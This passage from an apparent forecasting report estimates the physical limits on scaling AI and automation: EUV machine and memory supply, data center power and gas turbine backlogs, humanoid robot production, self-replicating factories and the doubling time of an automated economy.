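| 2029 | 460 | 50 percent | 114 percent |
| 2030 | 570 | 71 percent | more than twice the supply |
| 2031 | 680 | 107 percent | more than four times the supply |

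AI would need every machine by 2031 at the slower rate and by 2029 at the faster one. If other products kept half of the capacity, AI would reach its limit in 2029 or 2028. If the starting estimate were off by a factor of two, the 2031 date would move by nearly two years.

ASML expects a shortage well before then because it counts demand from everyone, including makers of phones and PCs. AI companies can outbid most of these buyers, so a general shortage of machines affects them later.

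Computing power would keep growing after reaching the ceiling. In 2031 the number of machines would still be growing by 19 percent a year, and the computing power from each wafer by 40 percent. Together, these would multiply computing power by about 1.7 each year, doubling it every 16 months instead of every nine.

### Memory and packaging

Memory is still the tightest bottleneck in late 2026. ASML said in April that its memory customers had sold out for the year and expected shortages to continue after that. The orders also suggest that memory makers are furthest behind demand. Heise online reports that they accounted for 40 percent of ASML's unfilled orders at the end of 2025. ASML expects its revenue from memory makers to rise 75 percent in 2026, compared with 25 percent for advanced logic.

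Memory and EUV are partly the same bottleneck, because memory makers are using EUV for more layers of each chip. In the calculation above, memory takes 15 of the 35 passes. But more EUV machines alone wouldn't end the shortage. Memory makers also need new cleanrooms and more equipment for stacking the finished chips, and a new fab takes years to build.

Logic wafers are also scarce, and TSMC says it can't meet all its customers' demand. But AI chip designers can still outbid other buyers for the wafers.

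Packaging, the main bottleneck before memory, has been easier for TSMC to expand. The wiring that connects logic to memory is much coarser than the circuits on a chip, so packaging doesn't need EUV. ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging in 2025. It uses an older kind of light and is up to four times as productive as existing machines, according to a company statement carried by TipRanks. Packaging could become the bottleneck again if the supply of memory and logic grew quickly, but chipmakers could probably fix that sooner than a shortage of EUV machines.

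### Ways around the ceiling

ASML's next standard model will process 260 wafers an hour and should add capacity around 2028. The company has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031, 43 percent more than today's machines. Even if every machine in use by then were that much faster, it would delay the date when AI needs them all by only about a year.

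High NA machines can reduce the number of passes. ASML says customers have replaced three EUV masks with one, and Intel already uses High NA for some products. If three layers of a chip need three passes each, High NA would replace those nine passes with three. A wafer that needed 20 passes would then need 14, so the same number of passes would produce 43 percent more wafers. However, a High NA machine exposes only about 4.3 square centimeters at a time, roughly half the area of the largest AI chips, so designers have to split such a chip into smaller pieces or join two exposures precisely.

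Taking wafers from phones and PCs gives a bigger gain, but only once. If AI chips' share of EUV capacity rose from 20 percent to 100 percent, their output would rise fivefold. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that covers less than two years of growth. AI chips couldn't take all the capacity, since data centers also need ordinary processors and people would pay a lot to keep buying phones.

More computing power per wafer helps most over time. If it grew by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 1.4, AI would need about 30 percent of the machines in 2031 instead of 107 percent. The chip technology loop could make up for slow growth in chip production through such gains, but they couldn't continue at that rate indefinitely because today's transistor technology has perhaps a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency left.

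Companies could also make AI chips with older processes. Chipmakers can produce 7-nanometer chips without EUV by splitting fine patterns across several immersion DUV passes, and ASML has the capacity to make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. Chinese companies already rely on this method because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. But the resulting chips need much more power and silicon to do the same amount of computation. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts, which is nearly three times as much per watt and about 3.6 times as much per unit of silicon area. Some of that difference comes from better design, so a modern chip made with the old process would do better than the A100. Where electricity is scarce, though, chips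 made with the old process would add much less computing power.

### What could AI speed up at the toolmakers?

AI could help soonest with software. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says that a language model from Mistral AI, a French company in which ASML holds a stake of about 11 percent, helps with the coding for ASML's machines. Many of ASML's upgrades are mainly software, and chipmakers can install them with little downtime. A 10 percent speed upgrade across 460 machines would add as much capacity as 46 new machines, without requiring new mirrors or buildings. AI engineers might also find ways to get more light through the optics or reduce repair time, though they would have to test these ideas on real machines.

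Building more machines is slower. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers, and one missing part can delay an otherwise finished machine. Zeiss has to shape, coat and measure each mirror to within a fraction of a nanometer. AI could find defects sooner or suggest a better polishing sequence, but doubling mirror output would still take more polishing and measuring equipment, and cleanrooms to put it in. Robots could help build and run those facilities if they were precise enough.

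ASML already plans jointly with its suppliers and customers and pays special attention to components with long lead times, according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. As with TSMC, better forecasts from AI or firmer orders could help it expand earlier.

Even a large increase in output would take time to matter, because new machines add to a much larger existing stock. Suppose AI and robots let ASML raise production by 60 percent a year after 2028 instead of 30 percent. In 2031 it would ship about 450 machines instead of 240. But the total shipped by the end of that year would be only a third higher, at about 1,370 instead of 1,030, again counting older machines at their lower capacity.

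## How fast can data centers get electric power?

Builders can finish a large AI data center in one to two years, but a big gas turbine ordered today takes three to five years to arrive. Developers get around the wait with smaller generators, batteries and spare capacity on the grid, so for now chips are probably harder to get than power. But if AI's demand for power doubled every year, the yearly increase would exceed the output of all the world's gas turbine makers by 2029.

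### What a gigawatt data center needs

A one-gigawatt data center runs about 500,000 AI chips, at about 2 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. It uses as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. The power comes from the grid, on-site generators, or both. High-voltage lines carry grid power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, directs the current and cuts it off if something fails. In an outage, batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start.

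Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs pumps, chillers and fans that can remove a gigawatt of it. The cooling units are large enough for researchers to count in satellite images, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

Epoch AI (2025) estimates that an AI data center typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, each day without power wastes about $16 million per gigawatt, so companies will pay a lot to get power sooner.

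### Construction and equipment lead times

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. These data centers open in stages, so a company can start using the first buildings long before the site reaches a full gigawatt. xAI set up its first Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building.

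Large sites don't seem to take longer than small ones. SynMax, a company that sells data on energy and construction, advises planners to stop adding time for larger sites and to cut five months from their usual estimates. These figures cover only projects that start, and many may not. Developers had announced that nearly 600 projects, with a combined capacity of over 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026.

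The table gives approximate waits for the main parts. The figures for switchgear, backup generators and cooling are the roughest because those waits vary a lot by size and supplier.

| Item | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | three to five years |
| Large transformer | two to three years |
| Switchgear | one to two years |
| Backup generators | one to two years |
| Cooling equipment | about a year |
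| New high-voltage line | four to eight years |

The range for power lines comes from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) and applies to advanced economies. The transformer figure is based on a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Manufacturers are expanding, but not very fast. Siemens Energy, for example, plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030.

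A developer can order most of this equipment before construction starts. A new power line is harder to plan around, so developers look for sites where the grid already has spare capacity.

### The gas turbine backlog

Gas turbines can run day and night in almost any location with a pipeline, which suits data centers. Three companies make most of the large ones: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In January 2026 GE Vernova had sold out through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). In July the company expected to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of the year, and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that it was already taking reservations for 2031. If that forecast holds, a buyer who orders at the end of 2026 will get a turbine about two years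 later than a buyer who ordered in January.

GE Vernova reported 122 gigawatts of turbines under contract at the end of September (GE Vernova, 2026), nearly double the 62 gigawatts it had reported a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). Siemens Energy has a backlog of almost 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026).

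Turbine production is growing much more slowly than orders. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts and planned 24 gigawatts for 2028 and 30 for 2030. That is growth of about 11 percent a year, compared with the 30 percent ASML plans for its EUV machines. GE Vernova (2025) also described a plan to build another 2 gigawatts a year of an older 90-megawatt turbine in France, which burns more fuel but has a long record of reliability.

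AI companies could still get more turbines by outbidding other buyers, as they do for wafers. Data centers account for only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's contracted capacity. Utilities make up much of the rest, though some of them may also be buying turbines to supply data centers. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that customers are paying extra for early delivery and currently care more about speed than efficiency.

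### Faster sources of power

A data center can get power without waiting for a large turbine. The times below start when the developer decides to go ahead and end when it first gets power, assuming it already has a site.

| Source | Approximate time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity | months to two years | local lines, hours of peak demand |
| Fuel cells, engines and small turbines | months to two years | factory output, fuel cost |
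| Solar with batteries | one to two years | land, long cloudy periods |
| Large gas turbines | four to six years | turbine backlog |
| New nuclear reactors | 2030s | construction |

Small generators have made some of the fastest projects possible. xAI started its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis on gas turbines and batteries. TechSpot reports that xAI put the turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it, said in 2025 that it could supply an entire data center within 90 days. But it planned to have the capacity to make only 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, so it couldn't supply many gigawatt-scale sites that quickly.

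Solar farms are quick to build, but they need a lot of equipment to supply steady power. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so one gigawatt of steady power takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels. Supplying that gigawatt through 16 hours without much sun also takes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At $1 per watt for the solar farm and $150 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, this would cost $6.4 billion, or about a fifth of the price of the data center it powers. The solar farm would still need more panels or gas backup for winter and cloudy weeks.

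New reactors will contribute little before the 2030s. GE Vernova is building its first small reactor in Ontario. It will have a capacity of about 300 megawatts, so a gigawatt data center would need at least three like it. Reopening closed reactors is faster, but few are in good enough condition.

The existing grid may be the quickest large source of power. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. At 1 percent, the figure rises to 126 gigawatts. During those hours, a data center could use batteries or backup generators, or pause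 some training. The estimate leaves out transmission bottlenecks, so the amount available at a particular site could be much smaller.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centers in space, where satellites in the right orbit have sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight there carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. Panels that convert 22 percent of it would need to cover about 3.3 square kilometers to produce one gigawatt. There is no air to carry heat away, so the satellites must radiate it. A surface at 57 degrees Celsius radiates about 600 watts per square meter from each side, so shedding one gigawatt of heat would take another 0.8 square kilometers of radiators.

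SpaceX aims for 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite. At that ratio, satellites with one gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tons, several times what all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. Launching them would take 100 flights at 100 tons each. It would cost about $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $2 billion at the $200 that Google's researchers think possible by the mid-2030s. The lower price is similar to the cost of a gas power plant, but the satellites would also have to survive radiation and work without repairs. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to supply much computing power this decade, and they would need as many chips as data centers on the ground.

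### How much power does AI use?

AI computing capacity reached the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. If capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach about 40 million by the end of the year. Older chips need more than a kilowatt per H100 equivalent, including cooling, and newer ones need less. At an average of one kilowatt, AI data centers would need about 40 gigawatts at full load. They don't always run at full load, so their average use might be about 30 gigawatts. Both figures could easily be off by a third.

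The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all data centers, including those that don't run AI, would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, up from 47. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, forecast, also in 2025, that its peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts by 2030 and that data centers would account for 30 of them.

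These forecasts imply much slower growth than AI has had recently. The agency projects growth of about 15 percent a year, while AI's power use has recently almost doubled each year. If it kept doubling, AI alone would account for the agency's entire projected increase by about early 2028.

### If demand doubled every year

American power plants generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, or 500 gigawatts on average, based on data from the US Energy Information Administration. The table starts from the estimate of 40 gigawatts of AI capacity and assumes that data centers use three-quarters of their capacity on average.

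| End of year | AI power capacity | Added that year | Average use | Compared with US generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 GW | – | 30 GW | 6 percent |
| 2027 | 80 GW | 40 GW | 60 GW | 12 percent |
| 2028 | 160 GW | 80 GW | 120 GW | 24 percent |
| 2029 | 320 GW | 160 GW | 240 GW | 48 percent |
| 2030 | 640 GW | 320 GW | 480 GW | 96 percent |

AI's worldwide power use would pass a tenth of US generation in the fall of 2027 and all of it in early 2031. If 60 percent of that use were in the United States, AI's use there would reach each level about nine months later.

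Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, and AI would need more new capacity than that in 2029. But 70 to 80 gigawatts of those turbines are for other uses, such as replacing coal plants, so AI would run short earlier. The remaining 40 gigawatts or so would cover AI's growth in 2027 but only half of it in 2028.

The growth rate matters most in this calculation. Doubling or halving the initial power use moves the date for US generation by only one year, while a different growth rate can move it by several years.

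| Yearly growth in AI power use | Passes a tenth of US generation | Yearly additions pass turbine output | Passes all US generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 2 times | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3 times | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

### Are chips or power the tighter limit?

In late 2026, chips seem to be a tighter limit than power worldwide. Memory is in short supply, TSMC can't meet all its customers' demand, and developers have found ways to power large sites within two years. But power is still a constraint in many places.

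Electric power could become scarcer than chips within a few years. If the computing capacity of new chips grows 2.5 times a year and their energy efficiency improves 1.4 times a year, the new chips will need about 36 gigawatts in 2027, 64 in 2028 and 115 in 2029. By the estimate in the previous section, the world's EUV machines could support that growth until 2031. Gas turbines alone would not supply enough power in 2028.

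But power has more substitutes than EUV machines do. A company can burn more fuel in a less efficient engine, build a solar farm or pay a factory to cut its use at peak hours. It can also afford these options. If a one-gigawatt gas plant costs $2.5 billion, paying twice as much for it raises the cost of a $29 billion data center by only 9 percent. So a shortage of power would probably affect where companies build and how much they pay before it limited how many chips they could use.

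Substitutes would be harder to find if demand kept doubling. In 2029, AI's average use would rise by 120 gigawatts, about the average output of all the solar panels the world now installs in a year. Power companies would then have to expand their whole supply chain, much as chipmakers would. More efficient chips would become especially valuable, because chips that do twice as much work per watt double a site's computing power without new generators.

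### What robot labor could speed up

As with fabs, robots on the building site would often save little time. If a data center takes 18 months to build but its turbines take 42 months to arrive, using robots to finish the building in nine months won't get it full power any sooner unless the company finds another source.

Solar power would benefit more from robots, because installing panels is repetitive outdoor work and the world's factories can already make far more panels than people install. If a data center and its solar farm each took 18 months to build and robots halved both times, the site could open nine months sooner, as long as the company had ordered its transformers early enough. Permits and local opposition could reduce that gain.

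Factory robots could also relieve the equipment shortage. GE Vernova expects to ship about 10,500 units of one type of switchgear in 2026, up from 9,000 in 2025, partly through extra shifts and more automation. In July it bought a small robotics company, Robotech Automation, to automate further. Large transformers are harder to automate because manufacturers build many of them to order and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand.

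Factories also depend on suppliers. GE Vernova agreed in October to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes bushings, the insulated parts that carry current through a transformer's metal case. Some of Trench's supply agreements run into the 2030s. Robots that only assembled transformers would soon run out of bushings, so robots would have to help make those too.

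## Could robots build robot factories?

Robots can't yet build and run robot factories without people. Nothing in physics or logic rules it out, but today's robots lack the skill for most factory and construction work, and there are too few of them. If robots that could do most manual jobs appeared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could probably make between 1.5 million and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. By then robots might supply most of the labor for making more robots, and the main limits would be parts, machine tools and chips.

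The hypothesis requires a large set of machines, spread over many mines, plants and building sites, that together make all the parts of every machine in the set. No single robot has to copy itself. For example, robots might build a motor plant, its motors might drive gear-grinding machines, and the gears might go into more robots.

### From von Neumann to a factory on the moon

The mathematician John von Neumann began working on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s. Many people thought that a machine could only make something simpler than itself. To make a full copy of itself, a machine would need a complete description of itself. But that description would be part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

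Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its description on a tape. The machine follows the tape to assemble a new body, then copies the tape for the new machine, so the tape never has to describe itself. He also worked out a mathematical version on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and proved that a pattern on the grid could reproduce itself.

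The environment in this thought experiment supplies spare parts that are already quite complex. If it supplies enough, replication becomes trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The NASA team wanted to know whether a factory could build a copy of itself from raw soil.

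One proposed design was a 100-ton "seed" factory for the moon. Robots would melt the soil into a paved floor and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract metals and other materials. Other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce its own weight in machinery every year. If each factory built its own copies, there would be 512 of them after ten years.

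The one-year copying time was an assumption. The team then estimated that such a factory would have to weigh 63 to 146 tons. This is consistent with the 100-ton design but doesn't show that a real factory could copy itself that fast. In *Self-replicating systems*, Vontiesenhausen, another NASA engineer, proposed a 20-year program to develop and demonstrate machines of this kind.

### How much of itself can a factory make?

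The NASA team's most useful idea was closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. A factory with full closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside. To reach it, designers have to add machines that make the missing parts, and the factory must then be able to make those machines' parts too. The list of parts and machines eventually ends if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part, and otherwise it grows forever.

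The last few percent of closure are the hardest to achieve. The team calculated how many tons of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each ton of machinery. Full closure took 45 tons for a factory made from 18 elements, and almost 3,000 tons for one that used all 84 elements in their estimate for American industry. In every case they examined, 90 percent closure took only 2 to 14 tons. They suggested importing the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

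A small import requirement can still limit growth. At 96 percent closure, one ton of imported parts is enough for 25 tons of machinery. But once the system uses all the imported parts available, it can grow only as fast as their supply does. A robot industry that made everything except its chips would eventually grow only as fast as chip production.

On Earth, the world economy already has full closure, because people and machines together make every machine that exists. Robot makers can therefore start by buying whatever they can't make, and replace human workers one job at a time. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories can quickly make more machinery but not the workers to operate it, so a good substitute for workers would let the economy grow much faster.

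### AI-directed human labor

People could do much of the physical work at first, with AI doing the thinking. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking and deciding rather than moving their hands. An AI could watch through a phone on a headset and guide an untrained person through skilled work. Shulman suggested using this labor to convert car plants to robot production. He estimated that today's car output, measured by weight, would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year.

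*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages, starting with AI-directed human labor, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and eventually nanotechnology. In the first stage, AI would coach individual workers, reorganize factories and coordinate large projects as conditions changed. None of this requires better robots, so it could start soon after AI became good enough, if workers accepted constant monitoring. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

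| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | the best workers in a firm produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average ones |
| More manual workers | 2 times | office workers switch to physical jobs |

Multiplying the three factors gives 12, rounded to 10 in the original estimate. But the factors probably overlap. Top firms do well partly because they hire better workers, so raising everyone to the level of the best workers would close some of the gap between firms. If half of that gap (in multiplicative terms) came from better workers and equipment, better management would add a factor of only 1.7 instead of 3.

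More labor also needs more tools. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, provide four times as much labor, but they can't produce four times as much if they have to share the same machines. Economists often assume that output rises with labor to the power of about 0.6 when buildings and equipment stay the same, so output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level (4^0.6).

| Assumption | Calculation | Total gain |
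|---|---|---|
| The factors multiply fully | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 times |
| Half of the gap between firms overlaps | 2 × 1.7 × 2 | 7 times |
| Equipment stays fixed | 4^0.6 × 3 | 7 times |
| Both | 4^0.6 × 1.7 | 4 times |

The gain could also be larger than Davidson and Hadshar think. They assume that workers' productivity follows a bell curve, which leaves out the possibility that a few people are many times more productive than average. They also rely heavily on data from rich countries. Shulman suggests that bringing the rest of the world up to rich-country productivity could raise output five- to tenfold, although he ignores the time needed to build new tools for those workers.

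The gain happens only once, whatever its size, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It would also be smaller for some tasks than others. A footnote in *The Industrial Explosion* calls it "aggressive" to assume that better workers and better firms would make factories reproduce six times as fast, since new factories are hard to build quickly.

### What robots can do in late 2026

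Large numbers of industrial robot arms already weld, paint and move parts, mostly at fixed stations where each part arrives in a known position. Humanoids are more flexible in principle, but few do real factory work. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that recent growth in humanoid shipments came mainly from demand in shops, theme parks and public places.

Factory use of humanoid robots is low but increasing. At a robot conference in Beijing in August, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that leading manufacturers are using their robots on trial production lines.

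Autonomous factories would need robots that can do a much wider range of work, including clearing jams, replacing worn tools and repairing one another. The robots would also have to be very reliable, because one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

Shulman said hands are probably the scarcest thing that human bodies provide, since robot hands are expensive and companies make them in small numbers. Better software could partly make up for the shortage. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

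Training data for physical tasks is also harder to get than data for office work, because someone has to record the tasks in the real world. AI-directed labor could help, since workers would wear cameras while following instructions. Davidson and Hadshar expect a gradual shift in which people keep the jobs where they have the largest advantage until robots are better at everything. Many early robots would be humanoid because most equipment is designed for people, but more specialized machines would probably replace them later.

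### How many robots can the world make?

Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't expect that pace to last, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Production has kept growing quickly since then. According to DIGITIMES, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

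These counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put the Chinese total above 40,000. Some of the difference may come from what each group counts as a humanoid.

A robot factory takes much less time to build than a chip fab. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and assembling humanoids is fairly similar to assembling cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States.

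Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times the size of Tesla's Texas plant. SpaceX and Tesla plan almost as much floor space for Terafab alone.

**Parts.** The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, mainly for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

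The table compares the supply of several parts with production in the third quarter of 2026, which was equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year if they used the whole supply | Compared with current output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 8 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 16 times |
| Torque sensors or precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 20 times |
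| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 23 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 71 times |

Other industries need these parts too, so the practical limits are lower. Complex hands could lower them further. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers adopted similar designs, a humanoid could need at least three times as many reducers.

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the current reducer limit in early 2028, but the limit should be higher by then. Reducers require precision of micrometers, not nanometers, and suppliers can make them without a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times.

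### Robot production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that demand is practically unlimited from then on. They assume the industry is making 200,000 humanoids a year at that point, close to what current growth would produce. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, so they would have only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030.

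| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible yearly rate, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
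| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |

A comparison with wartime production booms suggests 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière put more weight on the limits of factories and reducers. They think exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that robots get the necessary skills in 2027. If they got them in 2030, these production levels would also come later, though by then the industry might have more factories and suppliers in place.

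### When robots start building robots

The Epoch AI study mostly leaves out robots building robots. Its estimates assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers, because robots could contribute much only after companies had deployed many capable ones. Denain and Rivière expect robots' contribution to become important after the first few waves of production, when they would help build factories, make parts and collect training data.

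Final assembly would benefit least. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers if they employed about as many people per square foot as battery or car plants do. Agility Robotics plans to have more workers per square foot at RoboFab, its humanoid factory in the US, and at that ratio the total would be almost 800,000. Even then, one month's output of robots would be enough to replace them all.

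The supply chain needs many more workers, but robots might be able to replace them by the end of 2030. If humanoid output rose steadily from 200,000 a year to 5 million, manufacturers would have built about 4 million capable robots by then. If each robot worked 140 hours a week at human speed, they would do as much work as 14 million people working 40 hours. At $30,000 each, 5 million robots a year would cost $150 billion. Even if all of that went to wages averaging $20,000 a year, it would pay for only 7.5 million workers. The robots could therefore do all the work of making more robots, including at suppliers, if they had the skills and owners didn't use too many of them for other jobs.

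More labor wouldn't remove every delay. A large increase in reducer output would require more of the grinding machines that cut the gears, just as making many more mirrors for ASML's machines would require more equipment. The grinding machines also contain precision parts that have to be made. The feedback loop gets stronger as robots take over more of this supply chain.

Chips would be among the last vitamin parts, the ones robot factories couldn't make for themselves. Suppose each humanoid needs one logic chip of the largest size, and a wafer yields 40 good ones. Using the earlier estimates for chipmaking equipment, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 8 EUV machines. Shulman's billion robots a year would require more than 800, while all chipmakers together might have the equivalent of 570 at work in 2030. A billion robots would also need 2,000 times as many planetary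 reducers as the world makes today. Car plants might be able to produce that total weight of robots, but parts suppliers would first have to expand enormously or find simpler designs.

A skeptical participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Epoch AI's estimates can be extended for comparison. If the industry made 5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled its output every year, it would have built 100 million by late 2034, about seven years after the breakthrough. If output doubled every 18 months instead, it would take eight years. Reaching 100 million much sooner would require robots to speed up the production of gearboxes, machine tools and chips as well as their own assembly.

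## How fast could an automated economy double?

If AI and robots did all the work using today's production methods, an economy organized for growth could double its physical output about every one to two years. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so its first doubling would take longer, about four years. Both figures are counted from when AI and robots can do practically every job, and neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

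### Two quick estimates

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would have matched their existing stock in about two years at that rate.

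This figure needs several corrections. Some output has to replace worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, replacements take $540 billion of output, and the time needed to produce the stock's full value rises to 2.6 years. New factories also take time to build, and robots would cost money, though probably less than the workers they replaced. But automated factories could run day and night, and new ones could start producing before the whole stock had doubled. With immediate reinvestment, the doubling time is 0.69 times the time needed to produce the stock's full value, or 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar also think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is a year or less.

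Their other estimate is how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under AI direction, might get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That estimate is too optimistic, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose $10,000 of the $100,000 pays for factories that companies write off over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, companies would have to pay for the new factories almost at once, at about $100,000 per robot. The robot would then take nine and a half months to earn back its cost. Building factories that fast would also be expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two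 years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might account for half of a robot's cost.

The robot estimate also relies on today's wages. The first robots would earn those wages, but the hundred-millionth would earn much less unless there were also more factories and machines for it to work with. Davidson and Hadshar trust this estimate less than the one based on factories.

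*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives two similar calculations. In one, a $100,000 robot pays for itself in under six months, even after costs of $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs. In the other, a factory takes two years to copy itself and three-quarters of all factories work on making copies, so the number of factories grows 75 percent every two years and doubles in about two and a half.

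Both results near one year depend on large adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar chose by judgment, so the similarity of the results does little to confirm either one. At one point they describe the likely doubling time as "a few years". Neither estimate models the supply chain. A car plant can't expand without more steel, and a steel mill needs electricity, ore and machinery from other industries, which would have to expand as well.

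### From input-output tables to a growth rate

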